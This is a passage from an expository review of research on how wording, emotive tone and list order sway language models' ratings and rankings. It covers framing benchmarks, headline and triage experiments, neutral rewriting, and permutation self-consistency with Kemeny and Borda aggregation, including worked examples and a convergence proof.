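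The risk ratings resemble importance ratings more than the advice does. Loss wording raised them by 0.29 points on average, and by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%. Three people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and they also judged the risk 0.27 points higher under loss wording. If importance ratings shift by a similar amount, some close neighbours in a list with mixed wording would swap places, but items far apart in importance, such as a dam failure and a golfer's haircut, would keep their order.

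Equivalence framing has a fairly simple remedy, at least when the facts are numbers. In their smaller follow-up test, the researchers restated every probability in one standard form, and the share of advice that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Someone ranking disasters could likewise describe each one by the number of deaths and the number of people at risk.

### Emphasis in two-option choices

Standardizing how numbers are written can't remove differences in emphasis, because a writer can stress one true fact over another without changing any figure. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 24,070 two-option decisions to test framing that is meant to preserve the facts. The decisions cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles.

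The study reworded each case in three ways. The first retells the scenario to highlight a particular value, such as care for others or free expression, the second describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant, and the third makes one option more vivid. The study also used plain paraphrases to measure how often a decision flips when the wording changes without any intended framing. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

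| Rewording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted value | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Near or distant consequences | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vivid description | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Highlighting a value flipped 15 to 26 percentage points more decisions than paraphrasing did, while vivid wording flipped no more than paraphrasing. Paraphrasing alone flipped about 20% of Llama's decisions, so the paper's headline flip rate of 28.6%, which matches Llama's average over the three rewordings, exaggerates the effect of framing.

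The rewordings also always pushed against the model's original choice. For instance, they gave the rejected option immediate consequences and the chosen option distant ones. This is a sensible test of whether framing can overturn a decision, but ordinary differences in wording would not all push the same way, so they would probably flip fewer decisions.

A bigger problem is that the rewordings may not preserve the facts. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could reasonably think that only one of these descriptions fits a given post. Timing is often a fact too. Describing consequences as near or distant flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage decisions, compared with 42.2% for paraphrases, but a patient who will deteriorate right now has a better claim to treatment than one who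 will deteriorate in months. A language model gave the rewordings high scores for preserving the facts, and its scores broadly agreed with human judgements, but some of these flips may still be correct responses to new information.

Hwang and colleagues propose a remedy, VALIGN, that alters the model's internal state while it reads the prompt, without retraining the model. It has three parts:

- A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide it.
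- The researchers ask the model what values guide its decisions and record the direction w of its internal state at that point. They later add a multiple of w to the state h when the model makes a decision, which gives h* = h + αw.
- They compare the model's states for framed and unframed prompts and find the four directions, v_1 to v_4, that account for most of the difference. They then remove those directions: h′ = h* − Σ_i (h* · v_i) v_i.

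The average flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. The method needs access to a model's internals, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply it. It may also remove too much, because the four directions come partly from differences between near and distant consequences, which a triage system shouldn't ignore.

The researchers report that simpler remedies made framing effects worse. When they told the models to judge objectively, flip rates rose to between 50.7 and 53.1%. But with two options, about half the decisions would flip if a model's answers before and after the rewording were unrelated. The instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general, in which case the result is weak evidence about framing.

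### "More", "less" and "equal" in the question

A user can also reword the question without changing the items. "Is the election more important than the bank collapse?" and "Is the election less important than the bank collapse?" call for the same comparison, so a consistent model that answers yes to one would answer no to the other.

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested such wording on comparisons with a correct answer. They wrote 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems about two people, such as how much each spent on shopping. They asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Each pair came with 14 versions of the prompt. Some were neutral, and the others contained "more", "less" or "equal", either in a question or in a passing remark.

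To see which way the errors lean, they computed for each answer y

DirErr(y) = (number of times the model wrongly answers y) / (number of questions where y is wrong).

Most models leaned towards "more" even with neutral wording. With the neutral text at the start of the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that answer in 26% of the cases where it was wrong, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, did so in 93%. Adding "more", "less" or "equal" generally increased wrong answers that matched the added word. Wrong "equal" answers were rare with neutral wording but reached 94% in one condition.

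The detailed results for Sonnet don't fit this pattern. Wrong answers of "more" were more common after a remark containing "less" (51 to 58%) than after one containing "more" (25 to 28%). The direction of the comparison may explain this. In the paper's example, the remark is that Person A often spends more, but the label has to describe Person B relative to Person A. A remark that Person A often spends less would therefore point towards "more" as the label for Person B. Sonnet may have been following a misleading hint about the people rather than echoing a word.

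Some errors also came from confusion about the label rather than faulty reasoning. When the models had to reason inside a fixed answer format, they often calculated the totals correctly but then described the result from the other person's side. They made fewer errors when they could reason freely before answering, with most error rates below 30%.

These were arithmetic problems, not judgements of importance, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But a ranking built from "more important" questions would also be skewed by any bias towards "more". Asking the model to name the more important event makes it clear which event the answer refers to. The tester can then check for an effect of wording by asking separately for the less important event. If the model names the election both times, the wording decided at least one answer.

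### When the wording carries a fact

FairFund-Bench does concern rankings, and it shows how hard it can be to separate framing from information. Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent and education, modelled on real crowdfunding appeals. In one of them, a person without a working car has lost income and is two months behind on rent. Five versions of the request differ in the stated cause:

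- The request gives no cause.
- An accident damaged the car.
- The person put off having an engine problem checked.
- The person crashed after drinking and got a drink-driving charge.
- The person crashed after drinking but has since taken responsibility and started counselling.

Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked lists of requests, and divided $10,000 among the items on the same lists. The lists that compared causes included all five versions with the same name. Each version appeared equally often in each position, so position bias cannot explain the average differences.

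The stated cause and the counselling both had large effects on rankings in a list of five. Requests with an outside cause ranked 1.08 to 1.24 places (95% confidence interval) above those where the person was mildly to blame, which ranked 1.09 places above those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Adding the counselling raised a stigmatised request by 1.31 places.

The funding results show the same pattern. Outside causes received $469 more than mildly self-inflicted ones, which received $691 more than stigmatised ones. Counselling added $795 on average, but $3,508 for one model, Grok 4.20. Without Grok 4.20, the average would be about $586.

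Lukk calls the causes "causal framings", but they differ from equivalence and emphasis framing because they add facts, such as a drink-driving charge, that the other versions lack. Whether that charge should lower the request's rank depends on what the ranking is for. If priority depends on need, the cause seems irrelevant because all five people are equally far behind on rent. If it depends on what people deserve, fault matters. If the aim is to do the most good, counselling might matter because it makes another crisis less likely. The models' order resembles how people in Western countries judge welfare claimants in surveys, but Lukk warns against treating that resemblance as proof of fairness.

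Names make a cleaner test because a claimant's name shouldn't affect priority under any of these standards. Their effect on rankings was tiny by comparison, with requests with Asian names ranking 0.067 places below those with White names. In single ratings, however, the models slightly favoured Asian names, by 0.05 points. A shift in ratings, such as the one that loss wording caused in risk scores, therefore may not carry over to rankings, which may even move the opposite way.

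The prompt specified only "funding priority", which leaves the criterion open, much as "importance" does. Lukk therefore tried adding a criterion, either "who would benefit most from receiving the funds" (labeled "need" in the benchmark) or "who is most deserving of support" (labeled "merit"). The table shows the median model's gaps when dividing the money among requests that also differed in other details.

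| Wording of the criterion | Outside cause over mild self-blame | Counselling over none |
|---|---|---|
| Funding priority only | $165 | $100 |
| With need | $280 | $433 |
| With merit | $381 | $467 |

Naming either criterion widened both gaps. The increase under merit was expected, because fault and effort to reform are common reasons for judging who deserves help. The increase under need may reflect the wording "who would benefit most", which is not quite a question about need. The stated hardship was similar whatever its cause, but one could reasonably expect money to do more good for someone in counselling than for someone who may soon crash again. A user who meant "who is worst off" would have to write that instead.

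## Emotive tone in item descriptions

"Dam failure kills 10 people" and "Heartbreak and horror as dam failure kills 10 people" report the same event and death toll. The second headline has an emotive tone, meaning it uses emotionally charged words. A user can also express emotion in the request, for instance by writing "I'm terrified by all this" above five plainly worded events.

Emotive tone in one headline can move that event up the ranking because it changes the description of that event alone. Emotion in the request applies to the whole list, so the order would stay the same if it raised all five ratings equally.

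### Emotion in the request

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six benchmarks. The sentences expressed happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger. Accuracy barely changed in most combinations of model and task. On school maths problems, the largest drop across four models and six emotions was 1.8 percentage points. Stronger wording ("extremely afraid" instead of "afraid") made little further difference on medical exam questions. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

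All of these questions have correct answers, which may leave little room for emotion to matter. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) covers a task that depends more on judgement. Six commercial models discussed premature decisions with users in 324 conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, their endorsement averaged 18.6 for neutral users and 31.5 for distressed users. Neither experiment involved ranking, so a distressed request might still change the order of a list, for example by making a model give more weight to deaths than to money.

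### Zhou and Zhang's headline experiment

For emotive tone in the items themselves, the closest evidence to importance ranking comes from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. They took 30 real and 30 invented events and wrote five Chinese headlines for each:

- an objective baseline
- a version with a negative verb
- a version with emotional wording and an approximate number
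- a positive reframing
- a passive restatement

Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. Each model answered five times per headline and task, at temperature 0.3. The researchers also collected 29 pairs of published headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative headline, and tested the effect of giving the models the article body along with the headline.

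The table gives the severity results. The first two columns of numbers compare the emotional and positive versions with the baseline, and the third compares the manipulative headline in each published pair with the objective one.

| Model | Emotional version | Positive version | Published pairs | Bias removed by article body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | +0.19 | 75% |
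| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.54 | 80% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.39 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.32 | 64% |

Emotional headlines raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The increase is more than twice the 0.29 points that loss wording added to risk ratings in the advice experiment, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison. The published pairs produced smaller shifts, which are probably a better guide for a user who pastes real headlines into a prompt.

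Tone may not explain the whole increase, because the emotional version also replaced the exact number with an approximate one. A reader could take "nearly 100 dead" as worse than "87 dead" even without emotional words. Zhou and Zhang accept that the wording and the number jointly produced their result.

The paper also gives no confidence intervals for these contrasts, and its averages don't account for many ratings being about the same event. Agreement among the four models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rated the same headlines. If a few of the emotional versions happened to imply worse facts, every model would have shifted in the same direction. The results also come from only one language and one set of models.

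All four models rated the emotional and negative-verb headlines as the most misleading of the five versions, yet they still rated the events in the emotional headlines as more severe. This is puzzling because a careful reader who thinks a headline exaggerates would allow for that when judging how severe the event was.

There is weak evidence that some models do this. In the published pairs, models with larger gaps in misleadingness tended to have smaller gaps in severity. DeepSeek had the largest misleadingness gap (1.32 points) and the smallest severity gap (0.19). With only four models, though, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance one time in six.

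Zhou and Zhang also ran a reference study with people. Twenty participants each rated 30 headlines about the real events, seeing one version per event, for 600 ratings. They rated the negative-verb headlines 0.76 points higher than the baseline, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 1.18 calculated from the paper's test statistic. The models' contrasts for negative verbs ranged from 0.33 to 1.06.

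This comparison appears to concern misleadingness, because the paper plots the human result alongside the models' misleadingness ratings. It therefore doesn't show whether emotional headlines make people rate events as more severe. The researchers also consider the sample too small to show that people and models respond alike.

### From a rating shift to a rank shift

Zhou and Zhang measured ratings, not rankings. To estimate the effect on a ranking, we need to know how far apart the events' scores are, and the paper doesn't report this. Suppose the five events score as follows, with an assumed spacing of 0.3 points:

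| Event | Score with neutral wording |
|---|---|
| Dam failure | 4.2 |
| Election | 3.9 |
| Vaccine approval | 3.6 |
| Bank collapse | 3.3 |
| Extinction | 3.0 |

If only the extinction gets an emotional headline, a rise of 0.65 takes it to 3.65, past the bank collapse and the vaccine approval. A rise of 0.88 takes it to 3.88, just short of the election, which gives the same ranking. Either way, two of the ten pairs change order, and tau between the old and new rankings is 0.6.

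If events are spaced d points apart, an event that rises by Δ points passes about Δ/d others, rounded down. The next table applies this to other spacings. Its last row assumes that the article body reduced the emotional version's shift by the percentages above, which would leave a shift of 0.16 to 0.35 points.

| Source of the shift | Events 0.2 apart | Events 0.3 apart | Events 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
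| Emotional version (0.65 to 0.88) | 3 to 4 places | 2 places | 1 place |
| Published pairs (0.19 to 0.54) | 0 to 2 places | 0 to 1 place | 0 to 1 place |
| Emotional version with article body (0.16 to 0.35) | 0 to 1 place | 0 to 1 place | 0 places |

Emotional and positive headlines shift scores in opposite directions, so when two events differ in this way, the gap between their scores changes by 1.05 points for LongCat and 1.40 for Dots3. This could reverse the order of two events more than one point apart.

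Whole-number ratings can make the jumps in rank larger. Suppose a model rates 100 aid requests from 1 to 5, and 30 of them get a 3. A request that rises from 3 to 4 because of its tone overtakes the 29 others that shared its score. An average rise of 0.65 could mean that the rating goes up by a full point in about two answers out of three.

If every headline is equally emotional, the order mostly holds, except at the top of the scale. An event that already scores 5 can't score higher, so less important events would catch up with it.

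This arithmetic applies only when a user sorts separate ratings. A model that sees all the events in one prompt can compare their wording directly and might discount the one emotional headline or give it extra weight. Ratings and rankings can move in opposite directions, as they did for claimants' names in Lukk's aid benchmark.

### Tone as evidence

The models may be right to respond to tone. People write with more alarm about worse events, so alarm is evidence of severity.

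This is a sound argument when little else is known. In terms of odds,

odds(grave | alarm) = odds(grave) × P(alarm | grave) / P(alarm | minor).

Suppose, for illustration, that grave and minor events are equally common, and that writers use alarmed language for 60% of grave events and 20% of minor ones. Alarmed wording then raises the probability that an event is grave from 50% to 75%. If an aid request reads only "please help, we're desperate", a model that ignored the desperation would discard most of the available information.

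Once the description states the facts, the relevant ratio is the probability of alarmed wording for a grave event with those facts, divided by its probability for a minor event with those facts. If a report already gives the death toll, the number of people at risk and the state of the rescue, a writer's choice between "kills" and "horror" mostly reflects style. The ratio is then close to 1, and tone should hardly affect the rating. In intermediate cases, such as an early report with a provisional death toll, alarmed wording might indicate that the writer expects the toll to rise.

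Emotive tone is also poor evidence of importance when writers differ in how readily they use it. Zhou and Zhang coded 63,926 Chinese headlines from 2026 on a five-level scale of framing intensity. The top two levels, which cover suspense, threats and combinations of several manipulative devices, accounted for 17.2% of headlines from Jingchu Net, 10.1% from China News Service and 6.8% from Xinhua. They made up 25.2% of health headlines and 7.3% of finance headlines.

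Some of these differences may reflect which events each outlet covers. But a model that treated an alarmed tone as a sign of importance when ranking stories from all three outlets would probably rank Jingchu Net's stories above Xinhua's, and health stories above a bank collapse.

A model could correct for emotive tone if it knew the writer's habits. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BayesBench*, using simulated medical triage. A patient who reports the "worst pain ever" may be critically ill, or may have a minor ailment and tend to exaggerate. Seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, read messages from patients who described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them or played them down. The larger models inferred the patient's style better, but the models didn't reliably use that inference to rate urgency accurately. They tended to give cases of middling urgency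 ratings that were too extreme.

The article-body result supports part of the objection. A headline alone doesn't show that a researcher added the alarming tone, so it may be reasonable for a model to raise its severity rating. Supplying the article removed 54 to 80% of the bias, as expected if the models had used tone as a substitute for missing facts. The remaining 20 to 46% is harder to defend if the articles covered the facts relevant to severity.

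However, the bias could have fallen for other reasons. A headline is a small part of a prompt that contains a whole article, so the extra text may have diluted its influence. The article may also have supplied the exact number that the emotional headline left vague. A tester could check for dilution by replacing the article with an equally long text that has no information about the event's severity. If the bias fell just as much, the facts in the article would not explain the drop.

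### Emotive wording in triage and complaints

The same effect might also appear in medical triage, where patients describe their own symptoms. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to add mild intensifiers such as "really" and "very" to posts from a medical forum and messages from cancer patients. Five models and a panel of ten physicians then decided whether each patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or referral. Three physicians read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

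The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, after the intensifiers were added. The correct answer was the physicians' majority decision on the original text. The comparison covers only the 164 to 197 cases per decision where that majority stayed the same after the rewrite.

| Rater | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −0.2 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | −8.1 | −5.2 |
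| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −11.5 | −15.7 | −17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −1.0 | −21.4 | −18.8 |

Most of the models became less accurate, some by a lot. The physicians' stability is less informative, because the researchers had excluded the cases where the physicians' majority changed.

Emotion may not have caused these drops. On a wider set of cases, swapping the patient's gender without changing the tone lowered accuracy on visits by 23 points for DeepSeek and 14 for Qwen. Adding hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on visits by 9.4 points, slightly more than the intensifiers did. These models seem sensitive to rewriting in general. The figures also can't establish that stronger wording made the models treat cases as more urgent, because accuracy doesn't show the direction of the errors.

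The effect is much smaller for bank complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different age, region, education and social class, with instructions to preserve every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time.

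That range is less negligible than it sounds because the models awarded money in only about one complaint in ten. If GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions had been unrelated, they would have differed about 16% of the time, rather than 3.8%. Part of that 3.8% is probably noise, since GPT-4o-mini changed its choice among the three outcomes in 2.8% of cases when given identical text again.

Priest did not isolate emotion, which varied along with vocabulary, grammar and politeness. A decision about money also differs from a ranking, because a slight change in tone may leave a complaint well below the threshold for compensation but still move it past its nearest neighbours in a queue. There seems to be no comparable test of emotive wording in requests for aid.

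### Adding facts and rewriting neutrally

Shuffling the list can't remove this bias, so the remedy has to change the descriptions themselves.

Adding facts has the most direct support. Zhou and Zhang's result suggests that someone ranking news should give the model the articles, or at least a few lines on deaths, damage and people at risk, instead of bare headlines. This also addresses the objection that tone is evidence, because the facts make guessing from tone less necessary. But some bias remained in all four models, and long articles may be emotive themselves.

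The user can also have a model rewrite every item in the same neutral style before ranking. Priest tested this on 500 of the complaints, each in all 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in plain, calm and polite English, keeping the facts, and a decision model then read the rewritten text. The results were mixed:

- On a scale where no action is 0 and money is 2, GPT-4o-mini had favoured college-educated styles over high-school styles by 0.031. Rewriting cut this gap by 94%, to 0.002, and cut the gap between high and low social class by 87%.
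- Two of Jev's gaps reversed. It had favoured older styles by 0.015, and after the rewrite it favoured younger ones by 0.012. Its education gap reversed too.
- Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable for either model. Priest suggests that this is because a neutral rewrite is itself one more wording.
- The models responded to real differences in the facts about as strongly as before. Even so, at least one of two auditing models flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewritten texts, although both flagged the same text in only 0.2%.

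A smaller rerun on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reduction in GPT-4o-mini's gaps. The experiment also measured bias between groups of writers, not the effect of emotion on a ranking. It shows that neutral rewriting can remove an average bias, but can also create a new one and leave close decisions as unstable as before.

Rewriting can also remove useful information. Priest points out that distress can reveal that a customer is vulnerable, which some regulators expect firms to notice. He recommends using the neutral text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human review. The risk is greatest for short aid requests in which tone is the main evidence of need. There, asking the applicant for the missing facts would be better than neutralizing the tone.

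Anyone who adopts neutral rewriting can test it by writing a plain and an emotional version of a few events from their own material, with the same facts in each, then running both through the rewriter and having the ranking model rate the results. If the emotional versions still score higher, the rewriter is not removing all of the emotional tone. Similarly, rewriting the bank complaints removed only some of the differences in vocabulary. The writer's assumed background explained 72% of the variation in word choice before the rewrite and 32% afterwards.

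## Permutation self-consistency and its alternatives

Permutation self-consistency keeps the items' wording and changes their order, which neutral rewriting leaves alone. The model ranks the list many times, with the items shuffled each time, and a program combines the outputs into one ranking. Tang and colleagues proposed it in 2023. They adapted it from self-consistency, a technique for reasoning problems in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. A simple vote doesn't work for rankings, because every output may be different.

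### From shuffled lists to one ranking

The method has four steps:

1. Shuffle the items so that every order is equally likely, and leave the instructions and descriptions unchanged.
2. Have the model rank the shuffled list.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh shuffles until there are m outputs.
4. Return the Kemeny ranking of those outputs.

Unlike in a shuffle test, it is better to renumber the items after each shuffle, because that also averages out any bias the model has toward a particular number.

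If d(R, S) is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, the Kemeny ranking is the R that minimises

d(R, R_1) + d(R, R_2) + … + d(R, R_m).

Suppose a model ranks three events, A, B and C, five times, with the input order shuffled each time. It returns A, B, C three times and B, C, A twice. The table shows the number of disagreements with these outputs for every possible final ranking.

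| Final ranking | With the three A, B, C outputs | With the two B, C, A outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. A simpler method, the Borda count, adds up each event's ranks and puts the event with the lowest sum first. A's ranks sum to 9, B's to 8 and C's to 13, so the Borda count puts B first.

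The two methods differ because Kemeny counts only which event is ahead in each pair, while Borda also counts how far ahead it is. A ranks above B in three of the five outputs but comes last in the other two, which greatly lowers its Borda score. If we delete C from all five outputs, Borda puts A first, as Kemeny does. Borda's ordering of A and B therefore depended on C, which has no bearing on which of them matters more.

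In practice, the choice between Kemeny and Borda makes little difference. Across three sorting tasks and a search task, Kemeny beat Borda by less than 0.7 points out of 100 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On arithmetic sorting with GPT-3.5, for example, combining 20 orders added 10.6 points with Borda and 11.2 with Kemeny. Someone without a Kemeny program can use Borda instead by averaging the ranks in a spreadsheet.

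### When the combined ranking converges

Tang and colleagues prove that the Kemeny ranking approaches the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows. They assume that a true ranking exists, and that each output puts some randomly chosen items in the right relative order and arranges the rest at random. At least two items must be right, since one item alone makes no pair. The same must hold whatever order the prompt lists the items in. The proof goes as follows:

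- Take any pair of items. Sometimes both are among the items that the output orders correctly, and otherwise their order is a coin flip. An output therefore reverses the pair with probability at most ½ − δ, for some δ above 0.
- By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability that most of the m outputs reverse the pair is at most exp(−2mδ²).
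- With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that the majority is wrong about any of them is at most [n(n − 1)/2] × exp(−2mδ²). This shrinks to 0 as m grows.
- If the majority is right about every pair, no other ranking has as few disagreements as the true one, so the true ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

The number of shuffles this takes depends heavily on δ. If a model orders each pair among five events correctly in 80% of shuffles, δ is 0.3, and 30 shuffles bring the bound below 5%. In the weakest case the assumptions allow, where each output gets one random pair right and orders the rest at random, δ is about 0.05 and the same guarantee takes more than 1,000 shuffles.

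Tang and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the method as robust to arbitrary noise. The proof requires the model to order each pair correctly more often than not. If a model reverses a pair in 60% of input orders, adding shuffles makes the majority more likely to be wrong about that pair. A majority vote over five outputs gets it wrong 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 outputs does so 98% of the time.

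Items may have no true ranking by importance. The method still converges, but to a ranking based on how the model orders each pair of items in most shuffles. If these pairwise majorities form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking must contradict at least one of them.

### The results from 2023

Tang and colleagues first tested seven models on sorting tasks with correct answers. The models sorted ten arithmetic expressions such as 6 × 5 by value, alphabetised ten words, and put the shuffled sentences of school maths problems back in order. Each task had 100 lists. The table compares the median tau of 20 single runs with the tau of the ranking that combines them, both multiplied by 100.

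| Model | Arithmetic: single | Arithmetic: combined | Sentences: single | Sentences: combined | Words: single | Words: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.7 | 24.2 | 6.1 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 27.9 | 31.3 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 81.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 65.3 | 55.3 | 74.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 13.2 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 61.6 | 30.7 | 60.8 |
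| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 75.2 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 92.0 |

Every score rose. The weaker models gained the most points, but they also had the most room to improve. The average share of misordered pairs that the method corrected ranged from 19% for Llama 2 70B to 36% for Zephyr, with GPT-4 at 25%, so by this measure strong models benefit about as much as weak ones.

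Five shuffles produced about two thirds of the improvement that twenty did, and the gains from more shuffles shrank sharply after five to ten. Twenty calls cost twenty times as much as one, but Tang and colleagues found that running them at the same time added no more than 25% to the waiting time.

They also ranked search results by relevance and scored the rankings by nDCG@10 (here multiplied by 100). With 20 passages in a single prompt, GPT-4 gained 3.7 to 6.6 points and GPT-3.5 gained 0.5 to 2.0. A further test started from the keyword search's order and from its reverse. The next table gives the results for two standard sets of search queries, from 2019 and 2020.

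| Model and queries | Single run, keyword order | Single run, reversed | 20 shuffles, from keyword order | 20 shuffles, from reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2019 | 60.95 | 55.92 | 61.49 | 62.88 |
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | 57.64 | 52.66 | 59.62 | 59.59 |
| GPT-4, 2019 | 60.88 | 64.04 | 64.88 | 65.60 |
| GPT-4, 2020 | 57.78 | 60.20 | 62.49 | 62.27 |

In single runs, reversing the list changed the score by 2.4 to 5.0 points, improving it for GPT-4 and worsening it for GPT-3.5. After 20 shuffles, the starting order changed the score by at most 1.4 points. This remaining difference must be due to chance, since a uniform shuffle erases the starting order.

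RankVicuna, a ranker trained on shuffled lists, was the only model whose scores sometimes fell with the method. It gained 1.9 and 0.2 points when the passages came from a keyword search, but lost 0.5 and 0.7 when they came from a stronger search system. Losses that small may well be due to the same chance variation. They also fit Tang and colleagues' explanation that shuffling has little to correct in a model already trained to ignore order.

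### Later tests

The models in those experiments are out of date, but averaging over orders also helped two models from 2026. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models pick the most factually accurate of several answers. With seven orders instead of one, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Their system also combines the models' scores and signs of uncertainty, so shuffling may not account for the whole gain.

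Results differ for film and book recommendations. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested a version that averages ranks over several orders, using two small models on lists of 25 items. Averaging raised agreement between rankings from different shuffles from a tau of 0.45–0.60 to 0.63–0.73. But agreement on the top five items changed by less than 5 percentage points, and nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1, never improved by more than 0.013.

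Order was evidently not the main source of error there. One of the models reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.24 on the film lists without training, but 0.85 after training on users' ratings. The untrained model lacked information about what users like, which shuffling can't supply.

None of these studies applied the method to importance. Trienes and colleagues came close when they had models rate the importance of questions in five shuffled lists, but they used the repeats to measure how unstable the ratings were.

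Even without an answer key for importance, a tester could check whether the method gives stable rankings by combining the rankings from ten shuffles into one, doing the same with ten new shuffles, and computing tau between the two results. The lower the tau, the more the final ranking still depends on which shuffles were drawn.

### Which biases shuffling removes

Suppose that a model's score for event i in position p is

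v_i + w_i + b_p + c_ip,

where v_i is how important the model considers the event, w_i is a bonus from the event's wording, b_p is a bonus for the position, and c_ip is a further bonus that only this event gets in this position. If each event appears in each position equally often, its average score is

v_i + w_i + (average of b) + (average of c_i).

The average of b is the same for every event, so it can't affect the ranking. Shuffling therefore cancels this kind of bias, whether it favours the first, middle or last position.

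Reordering the items does not remove the wording bonus w_i, because the bonus comes from each item's description. For the same reason, Claude 3 Haiku's preference for certain names on résumés persisted after reordering.

The fourth term is the hardest to judge. Suppose the vaccine approval scores 3.6 in every position. The bank collapse scores 3.3 but gains 0.5 whenever it is among the first three of the five events, perhaps because the model gives more weight to alarming news near the start of the list. It therefore outscores the vaccine approval, 3.8 to 3.6, in 60% of shuffles, so the Kemeny ranking puts it ahead. Shuffling has not removed the bias, because position helps only the bank collapse.

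In the résumé and colour experiments, good options gained from coming first and poor ones from coming later, which suggests that position bias depends on an item's quality. Each comparison used options of similar quality, so position would affect them in about the same way, and averaging over different orders would largely cancel the bias. In a list that mixes a dam failure with a golfer's haircut, position may affect the items differently, so the average may still favour one of them. The experiments don't show how large this remaining bias would be.

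### Why pairs are harder to correct than lists

Yin and colleagues claim that averaging over orders or randomising them cannot reliably correct position bias. This seems to contradict the results of Tang and colleagues, who improved every sorting score by doing just that.

Showing the items once, in a random order, randomizes which item benefits from its position. This is fairer over many decisions, but any one answer is as biased as before. Permutation self-consistency also addresses the bias in individual answers by combining the rankings the model produces when the same list is shown in many orders.

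If a model always picks the first of two options, averaging over both orders gives a tie, which hides any fragile preference the model has between them. This is a failure when a hospital has to choose which of two patients to see first.

Longer lists offer more chances for a preference to show. Suppose a model rates the election 0.15 above the bank collapse, and the positions in a list of five add bonuses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. There are 20 ways to place the two events. In the 8 where they are adjacent, their bonuses differ by only 0.1, so the election wins. In the other 12, the event with the larger bonus wins, which is each event 6 times. The election therefore wins in 14 of 20 placements, or 70%. If the same two events appear alone, with a bonus of 0.4 for the first and none for the second, the first always wins, so each event wins half the time.

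Having only two orders per pair explains much but not all of the disagreement. A model that copies the input order produces a tie for every pair, regardless of the length of the list or the number of shuffles. Yin and colleagues also chose closely matched options, for which even a modest bonus can outweigh the preference, whereas many of the sorting tasks had wide gaps, such as 9 × 9 against 1 − 9.

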